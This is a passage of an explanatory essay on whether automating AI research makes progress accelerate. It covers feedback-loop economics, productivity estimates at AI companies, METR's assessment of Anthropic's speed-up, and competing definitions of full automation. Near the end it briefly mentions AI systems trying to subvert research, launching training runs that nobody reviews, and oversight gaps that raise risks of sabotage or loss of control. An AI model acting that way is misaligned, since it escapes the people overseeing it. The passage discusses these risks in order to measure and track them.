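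Code output gives another estimate. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried several standard economic models and concluded that, if each line of code is as good as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and nobody else checked his mathematics. A doubling over 16 points would be a gain of about 4 per cent per point.

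These figures are all averages over more than a year, and the response may have risen during that time. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If all of the gain had come from the last eight of the 16 points, the response over those eight would have been about 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold.

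Anthropic's tests show models improving quickly at parts of research. In one test, Claude has to make a small model's training code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code is, so it doesn't carry over to full training runs.

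Anthropic also tested models' judgement by taking 129 moments when a researcher had pursued an unhelpful direction and asking models what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the model's suggestion 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 per cent for Mythos Preview. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time, so people's best decisions are still hard to replace. Anthropic also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck.

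### What would companies have to spend on AI researchers?

The response can be estimated from spending, without asking staff how productive they feel. Cunningham and colleagues take an input's share of spending as its elasticity, so the response of research effort to capability is γ multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on inference for AI researchers. A 1 per cent gain in capability is worth γ per cent more AI researchers, where γ is between 0.15 and 0.3. Capability is measured so that the response is again the gain per index point.

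They don't compare this formula with the 15 per cent threshold, but with r at 1 and γ at 0.3, inference would have to take about half of all research spending (0.154/0.3) to reach it. At the lower γ, even spending the whole budget on inference would not be enough.

| r | Research gain needed per index point | Inference share needed if γ = 0.3 | Inference share needed if γ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
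| 0.8 | 19% | 64% | More than 100% |
| 1 | 15% | 51% | More than 100% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 34% | 68% |
| 2.1 | 7% | 24% | 49% |

These shares depend on the assumptions that better models are worth a fixed number of extra copies, that companies allocate money efficiently, and that 6.5 is the right response of capability to software. The value of γ is the weakest point, since it comes from older models. If a new model can do research that no number of copies of an older model could do, γ is higher and the required share is lower.

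The formula also casts doubt on the 9 per cent estimate. A response of 9 per cent would imply that inference already took 30 to 60 per cent of research spending, and it almost certainly took much less. Either the staff overstated their gains or γ has risen well above 0.3.

No AI company publishes its inference share. The share of OpenAI's research compute going to internal coding inference has grown a hundredfold, so it must have started at 1 per cent or less, but the increase alone doesn't show how large the share is now. If compute is two thirds of research spending, AI researchers would need about three quarters of all research compute to account for half of the budget.

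In an OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026), the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. Over 250 working days, $600 a day is $150,000 a year. OpenAI's research compute cost about $5 billion in 2024, or $1 million per researcher even if the company had 5,000 researchers. On these rough numbers, agents take at most about an eighth of spending, not counting pay. The average may be higher than the median if a few people run very large numbers of agents. Another fourfold rise, like the one between June and August, would take the share to about a third if other spending stayed the same.

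This growth also affects r, because the estimate of 1 is based on research effort growing threefold a year. If inference for research has become a sizeable part of the budget, effort is now growing faster than that, and r is below 1 unless software progress has also sped up.

To settle these questions, Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies for:

- spending on experiments, and on inference for research, over time
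- the number of researchers, separate from engineers and other staff
- total research spending, with an index of what the inputs cost
- the training compute of models since 2024
- trials that measure how much a more capable model adds to research.

Outsiders currently depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

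### How much of the research does Claude lead?

Anthropic released one such measure, the R&D Automation Index, on 17 September 2026. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude was at AL4 for 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. At AL4 the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, or higher, but none was at AL5.

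IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic built the index. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records from July 2026, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of Claude's involvement. Because Anthropic's own model rated itself, there is good reason for outsiders to repeat the exercise.

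A share of tasks does not translate directly into research speed. If the 26 per cent of tasks had taken the same share of everyone's time and now took none, research would run about 1.35 times as fast. If AI also doubled the speed of the roughly 64 per cent of work at AL3, research would run about 2.4 times as fast. The index can't show which estimate is closer, and neither includes time spent waiting for experiments.

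### Has progress doubled in speed?

Anthropic's public Risk Report of August 2026 estimated that AI had less than doubled the speed of the company's research. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a speedup above two times plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

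Later estimates were similar. The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7.

METR then made its own estimate, working with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It studied internal data on compute, training and unreleased models, and interviewed employees. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises the result. By October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training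 compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty.

The estimate exceeds the one in the Haiku card because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. thezvi notes that, based on the public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

In the calibration, the index rises about 17 points a year if software efficiency triples each year and training compute grows about 4.5-fold. If AI made the index rise 1.7 times as fast while compute kept its old pace, software efficiency would have to grow about 20-fold a year. The 1.7 figure is METR's central estimate without the fifth of the acceleration that it attributes to other causes. A 20-fold gain would be remarkable in a year when, according to staff METR heard from, AI mostly assisted people and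 rarely made fully autonomous contributions. Part of the rise in scores may reflect gains that are specific to benchmarks. METR warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify and could exaggerate the improvement. It also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster.

An earlier acceleration in AI progress has a different explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which are trained and used in a new way. A single change of method like this can raise the pace of progress without making each later improvement easier.

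Even a true doubling caused by AI would not show that the loop has passed the threshold. The threshold concerns what happens when outside inputs stay constant, but companies were hiring, buying chips and moving compute to AI researchers throughout the year. Research effort can grow faster than usual during such a shift, then returns to its normal rate of growth once the shift is complete.

Staff reports from October don't show a stronger response either. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, three times the March figure. If the index rose at the pace METR measured, it gained about 19 points in those seven months, so productivity rose only about 6 per cent per point. The response would exceed 15 per cent per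 point only if the October model stood less than about eight points above Mythos Preview. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, saying it could help competitors go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, said that many of its conclusions matched his own, and promised a report by Anthropic within weeks. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, compute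 or data over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the review and is not confident in that finding.

### Faster research without a faster economy

Benchmarks with clear answers mostly measure the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms, such as writing code that a computer can test. Most jobs depend on broad capabilities that are harder to check, and progress in those could slow while AI research accelerates.

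Suppose the software loops have a total strength of 1.1, so software's growth rate rises by 0.1 per cent for each 1 per cent improvement in software. Suppose also that each 1 per cent improvement makes broad capabilities 0.2 per cent less responsive to further improvements, perhaps because they run short of data. After ten doublings of software, software would be improving twice as fast as at the start, but broad capabilities would be improving at half their initial rate. Broad capabilities would accelerate only if the total strength of the software loops were above 1.2, so that software's growth rate rose faster than responsiveness fell.

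Cunningham and colleagues expect acceleration to be narrow at first, reaching mathematics, games and software as well as AI research. It could spread further if narrow systems found a better way for models to learn new skills. So far the wider effects are small. In a survey they cite of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

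For a single AI company, broad capabilities matter much sooner because they raise its revenue. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that includes this economic feedback loop but leave estimating it to future work. Their figures allow a rough estimate. With a response of 9 per cent per point, r at 1 and compute at two thirds of research spending, the combined strength of the loops reaches 1 if each index point raises the company's budget by about 4 per cent. With a response of 3 per cent, the budget must rise by 7 or 8 per cent per point. If revenue triples each year while the index gains 17 points, revenue grows by 6 to 7 per cent per point.

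That figure falls between the two thresholds and is probably too high, because it attributes all revenue growth to better models. It also assumes that the company can buy as many chips as it wants at a constant price, which is easier for one company than for the whole industry. The condition describes long-run acceleration, after chips and data have caught up with revenue. In the short run, investors matter more than customers, because they finance most of AI companies' spending based on what they expect future models to earn.

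## Is this a good way to define the boundary?

When people call AI research "fully automated", they usually mean that AI does the work. The accumulable-input test depends instead on which inputs grow in response to progress, so it can give a different answer. It is better for judging whether progress will speed itself up, but it doesn't measure whether people still understand and control the research. Its predictions also depend on semi-endogenous growth models, and other models also fit the historical record.

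### What else could "fully automated" mean?

The most obvious alternative is a list of tasks. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. On this definition, research is fully automated once AI does everything on the list. The list shows how much of the work AI does, but it is a poor guide to speed. Suppose a project has ten stages of a week each and AI finishes nine of them instantly. The project is then 90 per cent automated and takes one week instead of ten. Automating the last stage in the same way adds only ten percentage points but removes all the remaining delay.

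The list of tasks also changes as people move on to new work, such as checking what AI has produced. Trammell and Korinek warn that counting today's tasks may therefore understate how far off full automation is. They add that new tasks can't postpone it forever, because people do them with the same finite set of abilities, which machines could eventually match.

Another definition puts the boundary at the point where no human researchers remain. This is easy to check, but headcount is misleading until it reaches zero. Chan and colleagues point out that people may become more valuable while a few tasks still need them, so a company close to full automation might be hiring. A falling headcount might only mean that funding has run short. Regulation or slow adoption might also lead companies to keep researchers they no longer need.

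Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by defining "R&D automatability" as the point at which AI can, by itself and at equal cost, make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers. The definition covers what AI could do, whether or not a company uses it. But equal cost is a weak condition, because replacing a person who costs $500,000 a year with an AI researcher at the same cost leaves research effort unchanged. Effort rises only if AI becomes cheaper or the company can get more AI researchers than people at that price. The definition also depends on the price of chips. If demand for chips tripled the cost of running AI, research could stop being automatable even though the AI was just as capable.

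AI companies' safety policies mostly use speed or usefulness to draw the boundary. As Chan and colleagues report, Anthropic's threshold is AI that compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. OpenAI's "High" level is AI that helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. A speed threshold can be met by an acceleration from any cause, including a large delivery of chips.

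Instead of defining a boundary, Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures to track, including the compute a company uses to run AI internally, compute's share of research spending, how researchers divide their time, and which actions AI may take without human approval. They also propose counting defects in AI's work and incidents in which AI tries to subvert the research, which matter for safety whether or not progress accelerates.

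Each measure can mislead on its own. Compute's share of spending rises with automation, but also with larger training runs. Efficiency gains can keep lowering the cost of scoring 50 per cent on a benchmark while the best achievable score stays at 75 per cent. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of the measures detect automation only after it has happened. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) adds that they offer no "crisp gate" for when automation is excessive.

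### One laboratory under every definition

In a hypothetical laboratory, AI does every research task and costs less than the researchers it replaced. The laboratory's stock of chips is fixed for two years because its outside supplier has already sold its output for that period. Research effort depends equally on AI labour and experiment compute, with σ at 1, λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, which gives the loops a combined strength of 0.9. If software efficiency is initially tripling every year, it rises 7.3-fold over the two years instead of ninefold, and by the end its growth rate is 18 per cent lower than at the start.

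| Definition | Verdict on the laboratory | What the verdict leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| List of tasks | Fully automated | The slowdown |
| No human researchers | Fully automated | The slowdown, and the people who make the chips |
| Equal cost | Automatable | The slowdown |
| Speed threshold | Depends on the pace at the start, and progress is slowing | The cause of the slowdown |
| Measures from Chan and colleagues | Compute takes all research spending, while efficiency gains shrink | The cause of the slowdown |
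| Accumulable inputs | AI labour inside, chips outside, loops at 0.9 | Whether anyone oversees the research |

The first three verdicts don't predict the slowdown. Someone who tracked speed or efficiency would see it but could wrongly attribute it to a shortage of ideas. The test makes the cause clear, because AI labour keeps growing while the supply of chips does not.

Whether chips are inside the boundary does not depend on which company makes them. They would be inside if the supplier could fill any order and better models earned enough to pay for it. The same laboratory would then accelerate if each 1 per cent improvement in software led to more than about 0.17 per cent more chips. A laboratory whose own chip factory was already running at full capacity would be no better off than one whose supplier was sold out.

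The network-adjusted capital share, which Chan and colleagues mention only in a footnote, comes closer to the test. It is the share of each dollar that ends up paying for capital instead of labour, once spending throughout the supply chain is included. All the laboratory's research money goes on compute, so its ordinary capital share is 100 per cent. If 40 cents of each dollar eventually pay workers at the chip maker and its suppliers, the network-adjusted share is 60 per cent. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, updated in July 2026, finds that this share is flat or slightly falling in American electronics, so the industry shows no sign of moving towards machines that build themselves. But the measure is stricter than the test, since better AI can increase the supply of chips by funding people to make them.

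The test also omits oversight. Chan and colleagues define an oversight gap as the difference between the oversight research needs and the oversight it gets. The laboratory could have a very large gap even while its progress is slowing, with AI launching training runs that nobody reviews. For a regulator worried about sabotage or loss of control, a list of the actions AI may take without approval would be much more useful than the strength of the loops.

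### Who decides what is inside?

A sceptic could call the test circular, because in a model better AI leads to more of an input only if the modeller assumes it does. A modeller could let chips, factories and power stations grow with AI or hold them constant, depending on whether they want an explosion. Over a long enough period, almost everything in the economy passes the test, so the test no longer separates AI research from the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues similarly complain that loose definitions of recursive self-improvement could apply to almost any technology in history.

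The sceptic is right that the model can't settle where the boundary lies, but the effect of moving it is predictable. As long as more of one input never reduces the flow of another, moving an input from fixed to accumulable strengthens the loops or leaves them unchanged. Adding a new fixed input to the recipe, such as experiment compute, usually weakens them. Readers can therefore tell in which direction a modeller's choice of boundary pushes the result, and a modeller can publish results for several boundaries. For the laboratory, the loops add up to 0.90 with fixed chips, 0.96 if 1 per cent better software brings 0.1 per cent more chips, and 1.08 if it brings 0.3 per cent more. The dispute is then about how many chips better software pays for. This is hard to measure because companies also buy chips for other reasons, but evidence can at least help to answer it.

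The boundary can also fall within software. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues split software into the efficiency of training models and the efficiency of running them. More capable AI finds more efficient ways to run AI, so the same chips support more AI researchers, who improve training. This loop adds to the loops through training. If the training loops come to 0.8 on their scale and this one to 0.3, progress accelerates, but a calculation that left out running efficiency would show it slowing. They think the extra loop is currently weak, because agents given more money to optimise a small model's training soon stopped finding improvements.

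The test also measures a degree instead of drawing a yes-or-no line, which makes it awkward to write into a rule. Two laboratories can both have chips inside the boundary, one with a response of 0.3 per cent and the other with 0.01 per cent, and only the larger response changes anything. Other definitions arguably hide the same problem, since nobody can say exactly when an AI matches a "mid-career research engineer". A combined strength of 1 is at least a meaningful line, because growth changes from slowing to accelerating there, but current estimates can't locate it precisely.

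### Being inside is not the same as mattering

An input can be accumulable without adding anything. In the apple-picking model, once an agent has found everything within its reach, ten times as many copies make no more discoveries, but the copies still count as an accumulable input.

An input can also be fixed and hardly matter. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5 per cent and find that it has not risen appreciably. They consider an economy in which technology improves at a constant 1 per cent a year, land has an exponent of 5 per cent and machines can do all human work. Output would grow by 20 per cent a year, compared with about 1.5 per cent when capital's exponent is a third. Land prevents growth from accelerating further in this model, but people living through the change would scarcely notice the constraint.

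This problem can be fixed by reporting each input's weight as well as which side of the boundary it is on. The weight is how much 1 per cent more of the input adds to research, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, determines how the weight changes as the other inputs grow. If σ is low, an input with a small weight today can limit research later, like the weak links of Jones and Tonetti.

### More researchers, more products

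Growth has stayed steady while the number of researchers has multiplied. Everything so far assumes Jones's explanation, that ideas get harder to find. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* (Trammell, 2025) describes the main rival explanation. In second-wave models, a constant number of researchers can improve a product at a constant rate forever. But when the population grows, firms develop more products, because each innovator needs a small monopoly to recover the cost of inventing something. If 1,000 researchers work on 100 products and the number of researchers doubles, there will be 200 products, still with ten researchers each, so no product improves faster than before.

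The evidence on ideas doesn't rule this out. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity falls even within individual products, which seems to favour Jones. Trammell cites a reply by Aghion and colleagues that firms may abandon a product once it becomes too hard to improve and start on a new one with more room for progress. Trammell guesses that ideas getting harder to find explains most, but not all, of the long decline in research productivity.

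He also found that nearly all second-wave models have a strange implication. If ten researchers per product give steady growth, then a country could halve its range of products, put twenty researchers on each, and grow faster. If it kept shrinking the range fast enough, its output would become infinite in an arbitrarily short time. Any country or large firm could have tried a milder version of this, so the implication is hard to believe. Trammell sees two ways to avoid it, and they lead to opposite conclusions about automation.

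| Explanation of steady growth | Effect of automation |
|---|---|
| Ideas get harder to find (Jones) | Growth explodes once AI does enough of the work |
| Researchers spread over more products, and no product can improve faster than some maximum rate | Growth can accelerate without limit, but output never becomes infinite at a finite date |
| Researchers spread over more products, and this has been very wasteful | Growth could explode as soon as AI researchers coordinate better, even if their number is fixed |

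In the case with a maximum rate, robots build more robots, and research can speed this up only gradually. If the robots can add 10 per cent a year to their own number, and research can raise that rate by at most 2 per cent a year, growth takes at least 35 years to reach 20 per cent. Automating research alone does even less. Trammell and Korinek show that if research speed has a ceiling, unlimited AI researchers can raise growth only to that ceiling, unless better technology also raises the ceiling. AI researchers would then be accumulable, but adding more of them would soon stop raising growth.

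The wasteful case is a bigger problem for the test, because growth could explode without accumulable research labour. Coordination would be enough, even if AI researchers were no smarter or more numerous than the human researchers of several generations ago. Trammell considers this much less plausible than a maximum rate.

Firms' incentives can also prevent extra research labour from raising growth. In some models, firms invest in a better process only because it gives them a temporary monopoly, and faster innovation shortens that monopoly. Trammell and Korinek mention one such model in which partly automating research reduces growth.

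In AI research, the spreading of effort over products is probably a minor concern within a single company, because it can direct all its researchers at one model. Rival companies do duplicate one another's work, though. A limit on the speed of improvement is a more serious possibility, because long training runs must finish before anyone can learn from them. The choice between model families matters most for claims about the whole economy.

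### The knife-edge

In the semi-endogenous version that Trammell and Korinek use, growth explodes if

ξ/(1 − α) > β

Here α is the exponent on accumulable inputs in production and ξ is their exponent in research. If the left side is smaller than β, growth fades unless the population grows. Growth is exponential only when the two sides are equal. With ξ at 1 and β at 3.1, they are equal when α is 0.68, which is Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold, so growth fades if α is 0.67 and becomes explosive if it is 0.69. Nobody can measure the returns to accumulable inputs that precisely, especially in an economy that doesn't exist yet.

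The criticism applies more to steady growth than to explosions, because an explosion only requires an inequality to hold. If AI could do all human work and natural resources kept a 5 per cent share, α would be 0.95 and the left side of the inequality would be 20, far above 3.1. The criticism is serious for software alone, because estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

Even when the loops have a strength close to 1, a small error matters less than the labels "explosion" and "fizzle" suggest, because they describe the next few years poorly. Suppose software efficiency starts out tripling every year. After five years it has risen 183-fold if the strength is 0.98, 243-fold if it is exactly 1, and 337-fold if it is 1.02. At 1.02, efficiency reaches infinity only after about 45 years, and the assumption that the exponents stay constant would almost certainly fail before then.

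### Stating a claim precisely

Forecasts about AI research often leave out the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite two such forecasts. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. It is unclear whether that system would need a growing supply of chips to keep improving. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (a person with a strong record of accurate predictions) gave 8 per cent. A surge in chip production would also raise effective compute, so it could produce that growth without any feedback from AI to research.

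A precise claim specifies which inputs grow, over what period, and how easily they can replace the others. For the imaginary laboratory, one such claim is that progress will slow if only software and AI labour grow over the next two years, experiment compute has half the weight in research, and σ is 1. If σ were 2 instead, progress would slow at first, then start to accelerate after a little over a year.
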